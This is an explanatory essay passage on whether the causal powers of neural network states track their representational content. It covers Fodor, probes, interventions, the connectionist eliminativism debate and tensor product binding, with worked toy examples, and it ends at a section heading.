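# Whether the causal powers of internal states track their representational content in neural networks

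## Fodor's claim and how a neural network can test it

Someone who believes that it is raining and wants to stay dry will usually take an umbrella. If they had a belief about the price of bread instead of the belief about rain, they would not take it. Philosophers of mind call what a state represents its *content*. A state's *causal powers* are the effects it would have on the rest of the mind and on behaviour in different circumstances. Jerry Fodor (1935–2017), an American philosopher who helped shape cognitive science, held that a state's causal powers track its content, meaning that the state tends to cause what one would expect from its content (the tracking claim).

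Fodor's claim was about human minds, where it is hard to test. Nobody can go into a person's brain, replace the belief that it is raining with the belief that it is sunny, and see whether the person still takes an umbrella. An artificial neural network, a computer program made of many simple units that pass numbers to one another, allows this kind of experiment. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) ask readers to imagine a science of the mind with unlimited power to record brain activity and intervene on it. They observe that researchers who study artificial networks often have that kind of access already, within the limits of their computing power. The experiments need internal states to which a researcher can assign a content, and effects to compare with that content, but they do not depend on whether the network has beliefs or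 a mind.

### Contents and causal powers in everyday psychology

Fodor stated the claim in *The Persistence of the Attitudes*, the first chapter of his book *Psychosemantics* (1987). The chapter defends everyday psychology, the practice of explaining what people do by what they believe and want. Fodor was impressed by how well the practice predicts. A stranger telephones to invite him to lecture, he promises to be on the 3 p.m. flight, and days later the two of them meet at the airport; mechanics would have been no help in foreseeing it. A scientific psychology vindicates the practice, he stipulated, if it posits states that meet three conditions:

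- They are semantically evaluable. Beliefs are true or false, and desires fulfilled or frustrated, depending on how the world is.
- They have causal powers.
- The generalisations of everyday psychology are largely true of them.

The first condition involves content because a belief's content determines which fact would make it true. Hamlet's belief that his uncle killed his father is true because of that killing, not because 2 is a prime number. Fodor had three kinds of causation in mind for the second condition: drops on the window cause a belief about the weather, that belief causes further beliefs, and beliefs together with desires cause behaviour.

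The third condition connects content and causation. One of Fodor's generalisations is roughly that if someone wants P, believes that P will not come about unless Q does, and believes that Q is within their power, then, all else being equal, they will try to bring about Q. With "I stay dry" for P and "I carry an umbrella" for Q, this covers the opening example. The explanation works only if the person wants the same thing that they believe requires carrying an umbrella, and if carrying an umbrella is also what they try to do. Generalisations of this form can hold, Fodor wrote, "only because causal relations very often respect semantic ones". He called the pattern "this parallelism between causal powers and contents" and thought it among the most striking facts about minds, because it makes trains of thought resemble arguments. When Sherlock Holmes recounts how he came to suspect a doctor of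 murder by snake, Watson learns from the same list of thoughts both what caused the suspicion and what grounds he has to share it.

The claim is qualified by "all else being equal", and critics had complained that this hedge makes such generalisations empty. Fodor replied that geology has similar generalisations that aren't empty. For example, a meandering river erodes its outside bank unless it freezes, dries up or meets a concrete wall. Exceptions to a generalisation in geology usually have causes outside geology, and he expected the same of psychology. Fodor also compared causal powers across contexts and not within a single one, as Jones, Mulaire and Stich explain in *Staving Off Catastrophe* (1991), a critical review of the book. Two people may have equally strong arms even though one lifts a chair and the other fails, if the second chair is nailed to the floor.

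### How form can follow meaning

The parallel needs explaining because causes in a brain or a computer are physical. A voltage or the shape of a mark can make something happen, but it is harder to see how the fact that a mark is about rain could. Fodor's explanation drew on modern logic and on Alan Turing's mathematical account of computing machines.

On this account, thinking consists of internal symbols that cause one another. When someone thinks that it is going to rain and therefore decides to go indoors, roughly, a symbol with the first meaning causes a symbol with the second. Each symbol also has a form, its *syntax*, which Fodor compared to a shape. Shape can affect what an object does, as the shape of a key determines which locks it opens. Logicians had shown that, for many inferences, the relation between the meanings of premise and conclusion corresponds to a relation between their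 forms. An engineer can therefore build a machine that responds only to the forms of symbols but whose steps still fit their meanings.

The inference from "P and Q" to "P" shows how simple such a machine can be. R stands for "it is raining", C for "it is cold" and W for "it is windy". Each conjunction has brackets around it and an & between its two parts, as in (R & C). The machine follows three instructions.

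1. Remove the outermost pair of brackets.
2. Go through the rest from left to right, adding one to a count at each opening bracket and subtracting one at each closing bracket.
3. At the first & where the count is zero, stop, and copy everything to the left of it onto a new line.

The machine produces R from (R & C). It produces (R & C) from ((R & C) & W), because the count is still one at the first &. The same operation works for any two statements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* uses this point to explain why people who can draw this inference about the weather can also draw it about any other subject.

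The instructions don't refer to rain, and the machine would carry them out in the same way if R meant that the shop is shut. They still never lead from a truth to a falsehood, because & means "and", and "P and Q" is true only if P is. If & meant "or", then on a cold, dry day (R & C) would be true, but the same three steps would produce R, which would be false. The instructions therefore preserve truth only because the rule fits the meaning of the symbol. A designer ensures this fit in an ordinary computer, and the main candidate for producing it in a neural network is training, the automatic process that adjusts the network until most of its outputs are right.

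Neural networks contain no symbols of this obvious kind, which is one reason Fodor doubted that they could model thought. But he used syntax to explain why causal powers parallel content, and that parallel could hold in a system whose inner states look nothing like sentences. We can therefore test whether causal powers track content without settling whether syntax explains why they do.

### Three readings of the claim

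"Causal powers track content" can mean several things of rising strength, and evidence for a weak version may leave a stronger one untouched.

On the *fit reading*, internal states have effects that suit their content. For example, the belief that it is raining leads people to carry umbrellas, close windows and cancel picnics. This reading only describes a pattern, which could have any explanation or be a coincidence.

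The *success reading* adds that the fit explains why the system does well. Fodor plainly believed this. He remarked that thinking would be of little use without the harmony between what thoughts mean and what they cause. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor* recounts that he later said the most important fact known about minds is that thinking that starts from a true thought very often leads to other true ones. A system could satisfy the fit reading and fail this one. It might contain a state whose effects suit its content but get most of its answers right in some other way, so that removing the state would change little.

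On the *semantic causation reading*, content itself has causal power. In *Does Semantics Run the Psyche?*, Bogdan (1989) called it a dogma of the philosophy of mind of his day that attitudes have their causal powers in virtue of their semantic properties. The machine with the brackets is hard to reconcile with this reading, since form alone determines what it does, and philosophers still dispute whether content can cause anything. Experiments on networks are unlikely to settle the dispute, because a researcher can change what a network represents only by changing numbers. The experiments can test fit directly, and they can also address the success reading if they measure how well the network performs its task.

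### Units, activations and vehicles

A neural network consists of units, usually arranged in layers, with connections from each layer to the next. Every connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. A unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight of its connection, adds up the results together with a constant of its own, and often applies a further simple function, such as replacing negative totals with zero:

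activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

A network's *activations* are the numbers its units take on while it processes an input. They change with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed after training. The network has no central processor and no list of stored sentences that a researcher could look up.

A small invented network illustrates the terms used later. It controls whether a robot picks up an umbrella. The input r is 1 if a sensor detects rain, the input d is 1 if the owner has told the robot to stay dry, and each is 0 otherwise. Two units, h₁ and h₂, lie between the inputs and the output, which is the larger of zero and (h₁ + 3h₂)/5 − 1. The robot picks up the umbrella if the output is above zero.

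| Rain (r) | Wish to stay dry (d) | h₁ = 2r − d | h₂ = r + 2d | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The robot picks up the umbrella only when it is raining and it wishes to stay dry, as everyday psychology would predict. Rain adds 2 to h₁ and 1 to h₂, while the wish subtracts 1 from h₁ and adds 2 to h₂, so neither middle unit stands for rain or the wish on its own. The network represents each content as a pattern over both units, which is called a *distributed representation*. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes the general situation as a many-to-many mapping between neurons and concepts.

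Philosophers call the thing that carries a content its *vehicle*. On a map, the lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay written for people who study the inner workings of AI systems, recommends the distinction to them because their usual word, "feature", blurs it. One well-known article uses "feature" both for curve detectors inside a network and for the eyes and whiskers in a photograph. The distinction separates what a network represents (the content) from where and in what form the network represents it (the vehicle). In the umbrella network, the vehicle of "it is raining" is the direction in which the pair (h₁, h₂) moves when it starts to rain, two steps in h₁ for every step in h₂. A direction is the simplest case of a *subspace*, a set of directions in the space of possible activations. These directions need not line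 up with single units.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that machine-learning researchers sometimes call any pattern of activations inside a network a "representation", whether or not it has a definite content. It also relays the philosopher David Chalmers's point that a state might represent an object or a property, such as Paris, or a whole fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Beliefs in Fodor's sense have content of the second kind, because only that kind can be true or false. In many experiments on networks, the content is closer to a single property, and turning "black" into "this square is black" takes some interpretation.

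### Reading a state and changing it

Researchers usually look for content with a *probe*, a small model trained to predict some property from a network's activations. They run the network on many inputs, record the activations and whether the property was present for each one, and fit the probe to those pairs. For the umbrella network, training a probe for rain would yield (2h₁ + h₂)/5, which equals 1 in both rainy rows of the table and 0 in the others. A property is *decodable* when a probe predicts it accurately on inputs it was not trained on.

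Probes are usually linear, meaning that they only weight the activations and add them up. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) explains that restricting probes to simple functions keeps the method from becoming trivial. A powerful enough probe could compute the property from almost any record of the input, so its success would reflect the probe more than the network. Even a simple probe may detect something that the network never uses. If the umbrella network had a third middle unit that was 1 on Sundays, and that unit's connection to the output had a weight of zero, a probe could identify Sundays without error, although the day would make no difference to anything the robot does. Fodor required genuine representations to have causal powers, and *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) applies this requirement to networks by asking whether the states that probes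 discover cause the outputs or merely accompany them.

Answering this question requires an *intervention*, a deliberate change to an internal state during processing to see what effect it has. Researchers commonly use three kinds.

*Ablation* removes a unit, a direction or a connection. The choice matters a great deal in a distributed representation. In the last row of the table, with rain and the wish both present, setting h₂ to zero stops the robot from picking up the umbrella. But the probe for rain then drops from 1 to 0.4, and a matching probe for the wish, (2h₂ − h₁)/5, drops from 1 to −0.2. Because the ablation disrupts both contents, it doesn't show which loss stopped the robot. Removing the rain direction instead takes 2 from h₁ and 1 from h₂. That leaves exactly the state of a dry day with the wish intact, and the output falls to zero because the rain content is gone.

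An *interchange intervention*, also called *activation patching*, replaces an internal state with the value it takes on another input. Geiger and colleagues point out the advantage that the replacement is always a value the network reaches on some real input. The replacement can cover a whole layer or only one direction within it. Take a dry day with the wish to stay dry, where (h₁, h₂) is (−1, 2), and a rainy day without the wish, where it is (2, 1). The robot leaves the umbrella alone on both. Copying the whole middle layer from the rainy day into the dry one does not change what the robot does, because this also copies the absence of the wish. Copying only the rain direction produces (1, 3), and the robot picks up the umbrella. We would predict this action from a system that takes it to be raining and wants to stay dry, so the result supports the claim that the states have these contents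 more strongly than a mere disturbance of the output would.

*Steering* adds a chosen vector, a list with one number for each unit, to the activations to change behaviour. Adding (2, 1) on a dry day makes the robot take the umbrella if the wish is present and has no effect if it is absent. Both results fit the content "it is raining", which is a reason to carry an umbrella only for someone who minds getting wet. Adding twice as much, (4, 2), makes the robot take the umbrella even without the wish, so at that strength the effect no longer fits the content. Successful steering shows that a direction influences behaviour, but a researcher studying content also has to check how that influence depends on everything else, such as whether the wish is present.

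### Information that is carried and information that is used

In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish four aspects of an internal state that people tend to conflate when they call it a representation.

The state may *carry information*, which requires only that it depends statistically on something in the world. A person's heart rate, for example, carries information about their excitement. The information may be *useful*, meaning relevant to the system's goals. Information about the texture of a maze's walls is useless to a rat looking for food until the rat considers climbing out. The information may be in a *usable format*, one that the rest of the system can exploit. The signals that leave the eye contain all the information a person needs to tell a cat from a dog, but the brain has to process them much further before the difference is easy to detect. Finally,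 the state may be *actually used*, meaning that it affects later processing or behaviour.

A state can have some of these aspects without the others. The Sunday unit carries information in a convenient format, but the robot has no use for it. If somebody began locking the umbrella stand on Sundays, the information would become useful, but the robot would not use it until the unit's connection to the output had a nonzero weight. Neuroscience has comparable cases. In one standard experiment, a monkey judges the overall direction in which a cloud of dots is moving. Many parts of its nervous system carry information about the dots' motion, but one region stands out because interfering with it alters the monkey's judgement.

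Probes provide evidence about what information a network's internal states carry and, if the probes are simple, about its format. The tracking claim is about how the network actually uses that information, and only interventions, or careful inferences from how behaviour varies with the stimulus, provide evidence about that. Baker and colleagues do not rank the corresponding notions of representation, since each serves its own kind of research, but what a published finding establishes depends on which notion it uses. At a 2024 conference, they informally asked visitors to their poster how they think about representations and how they use the term in print. Some who thought in terms of downstream effects said that they publish on evidence of potential use. A report that a network "represents" something may therefore rest only on evidence that the information can be decoded.

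Geiger and colleagues adopt criteria from earlier work by Harding, one of the three co-authors, under which content requires more than information and use. A state represents a property during a task if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for the task, and the state can also *misrepresent* the property. If someone sprays the robot's sensor with a garden hose on a sunny day, the middle layer will enter the state that normally goes with rain, and the robot will pick up its umbrella if it wants to stay dry. Calling this a mistake makes sense only if the state means that it is raining, not just that the sensor is wet. The mistaken content then explains why the robot picked up an umbrella it did not need.

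### The basic test

To test the tracking claim, a researcher assigns a content to an internal state, predicts from that content what a particular change to the state should do, makes the change, and compares the result with the prediction. Errors can enter at any of these steps.

Researchers have to assign content to a state on some basis other than its effects. Some philosophers hold that a state's causal powers determine what it means, a theory Fodor rejected. If researchers inferred content from effects, they would always find that causal powers track content, and no result could count against that claim. In practice, they mostly use a probe that links a state to some property of the network's input. This does not fully determine the content. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) reports Fodor's argument that the causal path from a dog to a brain state contains many points, including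 the pattern of reflected light, and that causation alone does not single out the dog as what the state represents. In most experiments the rival contents predict the same effects, so researchers can put off choosing between them, but the hose case requires a choice.

A good prediction also covers what should stay the same. In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) based such a prediction on Fodor's condition, from a later book, that concepts function as mental causes and effects. Their networks assigned made-up names to pictures, and each name depended on the shape, layout and outline of the figures. After all layout information is ablated, a network should do no better than chance at telling apart names that differ in layout, but it should distinguish names that differ in shape as accurately as before. If the ablation impaired both abilities, it would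 show only that the researcher had damaged the network.

The test is too easy if the swapped states would lead to the same output anyway, because a state with no effects would then pass. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), an early study with interchange interventions, concentrated on pairs of inputs for which the swap produces a different output. A single pair still proves little, because a state's causal powers are apparent only across a range of circumstances. Networks have a great practical advantage over animals here, since a researcher can run the same network on the same input as often as necessary and change one state each time. *Representation in large language models* (2025) compares this to having a time machine.

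The same work warns that a state may have a causal role even when intervening on it changes nothing. Networks are highly redundant, and two states may each be sufficient for an output, so that removing either one makes no difference even though both were contributing. If the umbrella network held a second copy of its rain signal and could use either, ablating the first copy would not change the robot's behaviour. To rule this out, a researcher has to find the copies and remove them together. One vehicle may also carry several contents, so an effect that seems to come from one content may come from another.

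A change in the output is also ambiguous. Baker and colleagues illustrate this with frogs, which snap at small dark moving things. A stroke could disturb the snapping, and so could stimulating the right neurons to make the frog hallucinate a worm. Both would show that the affected tissue helps cause prey-catching, but only the hallucination works through what the neurons represent. After decades of research, it is still unclear whether those neurons represent frog food or small moving objects. An effect can be connected with a particular content only if the whole pattern of effects fits that content. The state must produce the right behaviour in combination with the right other states, and have no effect where the content gives no reason for one.

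## A small network that stores sixteen propositions

The basic test requires changing one internal state while leaving the others as they were. In 1990, three philosophers argued that certain neural networks have no separate state for each proposition they store, because they store all of them in the same connections. Fodor's claim would then not apply to what such a network stores, because there would be no single belief whose causal powers could match or fail to match its content.

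Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, used this point to argue that if networks of this kind turned out to be the best models of human memory, it would follow that beliefs do not exist. Philosophers call the view that beliefs and desires do not exist *eliminativism*. They did not claim that the networks were good models of memory. They expected Fodor, a critic of such models, to welcome the argument, since anyone who is sure that people have beliefs can conclude from it that the networks are bad models.

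### Beliefs that come and go one at a time

Everyday psychology makes three assumptions about beliefs that Ramsey and colleagues grouped under the name *propositional modularity*:

- Beliefs are functionally discrete, so a person can gain or lose one and keep the rest.
- They are semantically interpretable. They have contents, and everyday psychology generalises over people who share one, such as everyone who believes that dogs have fur.
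- They help to cause other beliefs and behaviour, and one belief can do so while another stays idle.

Henry, for example, wakes from a nap having forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, but he has forgotten nothing else. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, points out that "nothing else" is too strong, because someone who forgets that he unplugged the phone also stops believing that he unplugged something. She accepts the assumption with that qualification.

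The third assumption, which matters most for the argument, is that it typically makes sense to ask whether a particular belief played a causal role on a given occasion, and that the question typically has a definite answer. Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?*, follows the philosopher Andy Clark in calling this the principle of individual efficacy. For example, suppose a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and either belief would be enough for him to infer that the butler is lying. He may have used only his belief about the train and not his long-held belief about the hotel.

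The tracking claim needs something like this principle. If the butler had said that he came back by car, only the belief about the hotel would have exposed him. The two beliefs should therefore have different causal powers, which is possible only if they are different states.

Earlier computer models of memory met all three assumptions. In a model that Collins and Quillian published in 1972, each proposition has its own node, linked to the concepts it involves, such as dogs and fur. Deleting the node removes only that proposition. A search for an answer may finish without activating the node for "cats have paws", in which case that proposition played no part in producing the answer.

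### Networks A and B

Ramsey and colleagues built a network that does a similar job without such nodes. Network A has 16 input units, four hidden units (the units between input and output) and one output unit. Each proposition enters as a string of 16 ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the property. An output near 1 means "true" and an output near 0 means "false". The training set contained ten true and six false propositions. The table shows four of them, plus one that the researchers later added for a second network.

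| Proposition | Animal | Property | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | 1 |
| Cats have fur | 11001100 | 00001111 | 1 |
| Fish have gills | 11110000 | 00000011 | 1 |
| Cats have gills | 11001100 | 00000011 | 0 |
| Fish have eggs (Network B only) | 11110000 | 11001000 | 1 |

The network was trained by backpropagation, which works out how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts the weight accordingly. Training stopped when every true proposition produced an output above 0.9 and every false one produced an output below 0.1. The network also correctly classified two propositions outside the training set, "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

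Network A stores its sixteen propositions about animals in 73 numbers: 64 weights from the inputs to the hidden units, four from the hidden units to the output, and five constants. "Dogs have fur" switches on eight inputs, which affect the hidden units through 32 connections. "Cats have fur" uses 24 of the same 32. Each weight therefore helps to produce the answers to many propositions, and each answer depends on many weights. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it "simply makes no sense to ask" whether the representation of a particular proposition played a causal role in an answer. *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis* (Calvo Garzon, 1999) quotes Clark's analogy for the difference between this kind of storage and storing each proposition separately. One can keep sentences on slips of paper in a drawer and take them out one at a time, or turn each sentence into a pot of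 coloured ink and pour all the pots into one vat.

Network B had the same design and training, with "Fish have eggs" as a seventeenth proposition. In Collins and Quillian's model, adding this proposition would add one node. But the weights of the two networks differed in many places, and none of the differences corresponded to the added proposition. Ramsey and colleagues also concluded that countless networks could store the information that dogs have fur, and that their units and weights would have nothing in common that a scientific generalisation could use. In everyday psychology, by contrast, people who believe that dogs have fur count as a natural group.

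Two training runs can end with very different weights even when the examples are identical, so the widespread differences between A and B do not show that the extra proposition has to be spread across the network. The input codes allow it to be added by changing only eight weights. The ninth and tenth inputs are 0 for all sixteen original propositions and 1 for "Fish have eggs". A weight multiplied by zero contributes nothing, so changing the eight weights that lead from these two inputs would not affect any of the sixteen answers. Large enough weights with the right signs would push every hidden unit in the direction that raises the output, and Network A would then accept "Fish have eggs". It would make sense to ask whether those eight weights played a role when the network answered a question about dogs and fur, and the answer would be no.

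This edit is crude, because the network would also accept "Dogs have eggs". A defender of the argument could add that eight identifiable weights are the kind of local storage that Network A was meant to lack. A better counterexample would have to remove or add one proposition stored across the same weights as the others.

### Whether a spread-out state can act

Egan set out the argument in four steps:

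1. The network has no separate, identifiable parts that represent individual propositions.
2. Therefore, the representation of a particular proposition plays no causal role in what the network computes.
3. Everyday psychology holds that particular beliefs do play causal roles on particular occasions.
4. Therefore, if the best models of human thought are networks of this kind, everyday psychology is false.

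She accepted the first step for a wide range of networks but denied that the second follows. The inference requires that a representation be a separate part to have effects, and Ramsey and colleagues gave no argument for that. A crowd, for example, can block a road even though no single person in it does. Clapin (1991), in *Connectionism isn't magic*, had already argued that people can accept the network as a model of something cognitive without giving up everyday psychology, even if nobody can readily find symbols in the network.

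Egan's reply exposes a gap in the argument but does not show that the second step is false. The propositions in Network A are spread out, and they also share their weights. If the same weights store everything, it is unclear how one proposition could be active while another is idle. Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, took the argument's central idea to be that whenever the units and connections that encode one representation are active, all the other representations encoded in them must be active too. They answered with a counterexample, which Egan describes as a very simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation even though its storage is distributed.

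A hypothetical network that stores propositions shows how this is possible. It has four inputs, one output and no hidden units, and each proposition has a code of four numbers.

| Proposition | Code |
|---|---|
| The hotel is closed | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| The train is out of service | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| Dogs have fur | 1, −1, 1, −1 |

The network stores all three propositions by using the sums of their codes as weights: 3, 1, 1 and −1. To check whether a proposition is stored, one enters its code, multiplies each number by the corresponding weight, adds the results and divides by four. The hotel proposition gives (3 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 1, and the other two also give 1. An unstored proposition with the code 1, −1, −1, 1 gives 0.

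Subtracting the code for "Dogs have fur" from the weights leaves 2, 2, 0 and 0. The hotel and the train still give 1, and the dogs now give 0, so the subtraction changes every weight but only one answer. The memory also satisfies the principle of individual efficacy. When someone asks about the hotel, the stored code for the dogs contributes 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0 to the total, so it has no effect on the answer even though all the weights that carry it are in use. The memory represents each proposition as a direction in the space of possible weights, much as the umbrella network represented rain as a direction in the space of activations.

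Such examples refute the claim that shared storage always rules out separate effects, but they do not show that Network A has separable representations. The memory's codes do not interfere with each other because any two of them agree in two places and differ in the other two. The codes in Network A overlap unevenly, its hidden units do not simply add up their inputs, and nothing in its training required the propositions to be kept apart. Ramsey and colleagues had conceded that a network might contain a hidden, functionally discrete encoding and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought their critics had to show that such an encoding was likely. Whether a trained network has one is therefore an empirical question, which researchers have since investigated by editing single facts in language models.

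Egan also argued that even if distributed representations had no causal role in a theory of the network, beliefs could still be causes in everyday psychology. She compared this to genetics, where a gene can cause sickle-cell anaemia even if the chemical structure that makes it up has no special significance in biochemistry. The example is unfortunate, since biologists had traced the disease to a single changed letter of DNA well before 1995, but her general point does not depend on it. This defence may protect the view that people have beliefs, but it is little use for testing the tracking claim in a network because it does not identify a state to change.

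### Which belief did the work

Clark proposed that a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. This test picks out the active belief without locating it in the network. Someone who sees a car crash and dials 999, for example, would not have dialled without believing that there had been a crash, but would have dialled even without believing that cats have fur.

Stich replied with the case of Clouseau. Suppose Clouseau's belief about the train led him to his conclusion. Without that belief, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion, so Clark's rule would wrongly count the belief as idle. Ablation has the same problem when a network contains duplicate signals. To learn which copy was responsible on a particular run, a researcher has to measure what each one contributed, which can be done by arithmetic in the four-input memory.

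Clark later took the more radical line that everyday psychology doesn't have to treat beliefs and desires as straightforward causes, according to *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, Stich's (1994) review of a book by Clark. If Clark is right, no discovery about the inside of a network could refute everyday psychology on this point. But his view saves beliefs by giving up the connection between content and causation that Fodor thought so striking. Stich complained that philosophers on both sides, himself included, had been announcing what ordinary people assume about beliefs without collecting any evidence. By then he also doubted the last step of the 1990 argument, because a theory can be badly wrong about things that exist, as ancient astronomy was about the planets.

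The same review describes William Ramsey's more basic worry that the word "representation" explains nothing in research on these networks. The worry has some force for Network A, because its 73 numbers determine every answer it gives, and adding that it "represents" that dogs have fur does not by itself predict anything more. Talk of content becomes useful if it predicts results that nobody has yet observed, such as which other answers will change after an edit. *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (Shea, 2003) defends the idea that such networks have contents and sets a related condition, that a useful division of a system into content-bearing states must correspond to causal processes inside it.

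### Stored and active information

Some critics suggested that the network's beliefs are patterns of activation in its hidden units. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take on a particular pattern, and each other proposition produces a different one. Ramsey and colleagues answered that these patterns don't last, as beliefs do. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, though they were not thinking about it a moment ago. A person also has a vast number of beliefs at once, while a network has only one pattern of activation at a time. Ramsey and colleagues also rejected the idea that a belief is the network's lasting disposition to produce a pattern. The same weights underlie all these dispositions, so they saw no way to say that one disposition contributed to an answer and another did not.

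Their reply depends on the difference between information stored in the weights and information carried by the current activations. In the umbrella network, the weights store the policy of picking up an umbrella when it rains and the owner wants to stay dry, and they don't change with the weather. "It is raining" is active information, present in the middle layer only while the sensor detects rain. Egan suggests dividing beliefs in the same way. The weights and the network's learning history would explain standing beliefs, and the current activations would explain the beliefs at work on a particular occasion.

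Clark's best-known reply to the 1990 argument concerned active information. Calvo Garzon recounts that Clark appealed to NETtalk, a network that Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained in the 1980s to turn text into speech. They recorded the activations of its hidden units on many inputs and repeatedly grouped the most similar patterns together. The patterns for vowels formed one large group and those for consonants another, with smaller groups inside each. Clark argued that if a pattern belongs to a group that can properly be labelled "dogs have fur", we may say that the network gave its answer because it believed that dogs have fur. He also bet that any system complex enough to have beliefs would show such groups, so that networks with different weights could share a belief.

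Stich and Ted Warfield thought Clark would lose the bet, because many networks could learn to read text aloud, and those with different numbers of hidden units would tend to divide up their activations differently. Later evidence was more favourable to Clark. Laakso and Cottrell trained networks with between one and ten hidden units to classify colours, using several input codes. They found that the distances between activation patterns in one network correlated very highly with the corresponding distances in another. Calvo Garzon called the result a stand-off, since nobody knew whether it would hold for networks with hundreds or thousands of hidden units.

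He nevertheless sided with the eliminativists, arguing that only individual patterns are active and that a group of patterns is a statistical summary, which cannot cause anything. Clark had anticipated this objection and replied that chemistry also groups different physical structures into types and treats those types as causes. An interchange intervention, which replaces one pattern with another, can make the disagreement more concrete. If a replacement from the same group leaves later processing unchanged, while one from a different group changes it as the labels predict, then the grouping captures a causal difference, whether or not the group itself is called a cause.

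Even if Clark is completely right here, part of the 1990 argument remains unanswered. Clouseau holds his belief about the hotel all along, and he may or may not draw on it when he thinks about the butler. Groups of activation patterns show what is active when a network processes a proposition, but not which stored propositions it drew on. Most later experiments on the tracking claim have the same limit, because they change the activations but not the weights.

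They still test much of what Fodor claimed. As Egan notes, models that store sentence-like symbols cannot have a separate symbol for every standing belief either, because people have too many beliefs. Defenders of such models, including Fodor, required explicit symbols only for beliefs that figure in what he called "episodes in mental processes". The thoughts that led Holmes to suspect the doctor were such episodes, and their closest counterparts in a network are its activations.

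## Whether the parts of a compound representation have effects of their own

The thought that John loves Mary and the thought that Mary loves John involve the same two people and the same relation, but they should have different effects. Someone who has the first thought will expect John to be upset if Mary moves away, and someone who has the second will expect Mary to be upset if John does. Fodor believed that thoughts have parts, much as sentences have words, and that a thought's causal powers depend on its parts and their arrangement. He doubted that the activations of a neural network could have such parts, and researchers have since tested this by trying to change one part at a time.

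### Why Fodor wanted thoughts to have parts

Fodor developed the argument with the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They started from the observation that anyone who can think one thought can also think others with related contents. For example, anyone who can think that John loves Mary seems able to think that Mary loves John. They called this property *systematicity*.

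They explained it by saying that the two thoughts share constituents. If the first thought is a complex symbol made from symbols for John, loving and Mary, then anyone who can build it already has everything needed to build the second. Tetzlaff (2006), who defends Fodor's side in the dissertation *Bee-ing There*, adds that systematicity is a law with exceptions, since brain damage might conceivably leave a person able to think only one of the two thoughts.

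Constituents would also explain how causal powers can track content across so many thoughts. Ten names and ten verbs are enough for 900 thoughts about one person's relation to another, such as the thought that John loves Mary. Each implies that someone stands in that relation to the second person, in this case that someone loves Mary. A system that can replace the first name with "someone" can make all 900 inferences by one rule, just as the machine with the brackets could handle any conjunction. If each thought were a single state without parts, the system would need 900 separate causal connections, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if they all fit the thoughts' contents.

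The explanation therefore requires that complex representations consist of simpler ones, whose contents and arrangement determine the content of the whole, and that the processes operating on a representation respond to its structure. Ordinary symbol systems meet both requirements. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought a neural network could meet them only by serving as the hardware for such a system.

### Multiplying fillers by roles

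The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky answered in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* with a way to build structured representations out of activations alone. His method separates the things a representation is about, called *fillers*, from the *roles* they play. In "John loves Mary", John fills the role of lover and Mary the role of loved. Each filler and each role has its own vector. Multiplying every number in a filler's vector by every number in a role's vector gives their *tensor product*, which binds the filler to the role. The representation of the whole thought is the sum of these products.

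Suppose the vector for John is (2, 1), Mary is (1, 3), the lover role is (1, 1) and the loved role is (1, −1). The vector for John as lover is then (2×1, 2×1, 1×1, 1×1), or (2, 2, 1, 1). The vectors for the two thoughts are as follows.

| Thought | Lover part | Loved part | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | 2, 2, 1, 1 | 1, −1, 3, −3 | 3, 1, 4, −2 |
| Mary loves John | 1, 1, 3, 3 | 2, −2, 1, −1 | 3, −1, 4, 2 |

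Adding the vectors for John and Mary without roles would give (3, 4) for both thoughts, so the difference between them would be lost. With roles, the same vectors give two different patterns over four units.

Weighted sums recover the fillers. Half the sum of the first two numbers and half the sum of the last two give the lover's vector. For "John loves Mary" these are (3 + 1)/2 = 2 and (4 − 2)/2 = 1, which is John's vector. Half the differences, (3 − 1)/2 = 1 and (4 + 2)/2 = 3, give the vector for Mary, who is loved. The recovery is exact because the role vectors are at right angles.

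One can also replace a filler. Let Sue be (4, 3), so that Sue as lover is (4, 4, 3, 3). Subtracting John's part from "John loves Mary" and adding Sue's gives

(3, 1, 4, −2) − (2, 2, 1, 1) + (4, 4, 3, 3) = (5, 3, 6, 0).

This is exactly the pattern for "Sue loves Mary". All four activations have changed, but the recovery sums show that only the lover has, since they now give (4, 3) for the lover and still give (1, 3) for the loved.

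Larger structures work the same way, because a finished sum can fill a role in a bigger one. Smolensky used this to turn the trees linguists use to describe sentences into vectors, with one role for left branches and another for right branches. The scheme also offers an explanation of systematicity, because a network that can produce the pattern for "John loves Mary" by these operations has the vectors and operations it needs for "Mary loves John".

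### Whether a part must be present to have effects

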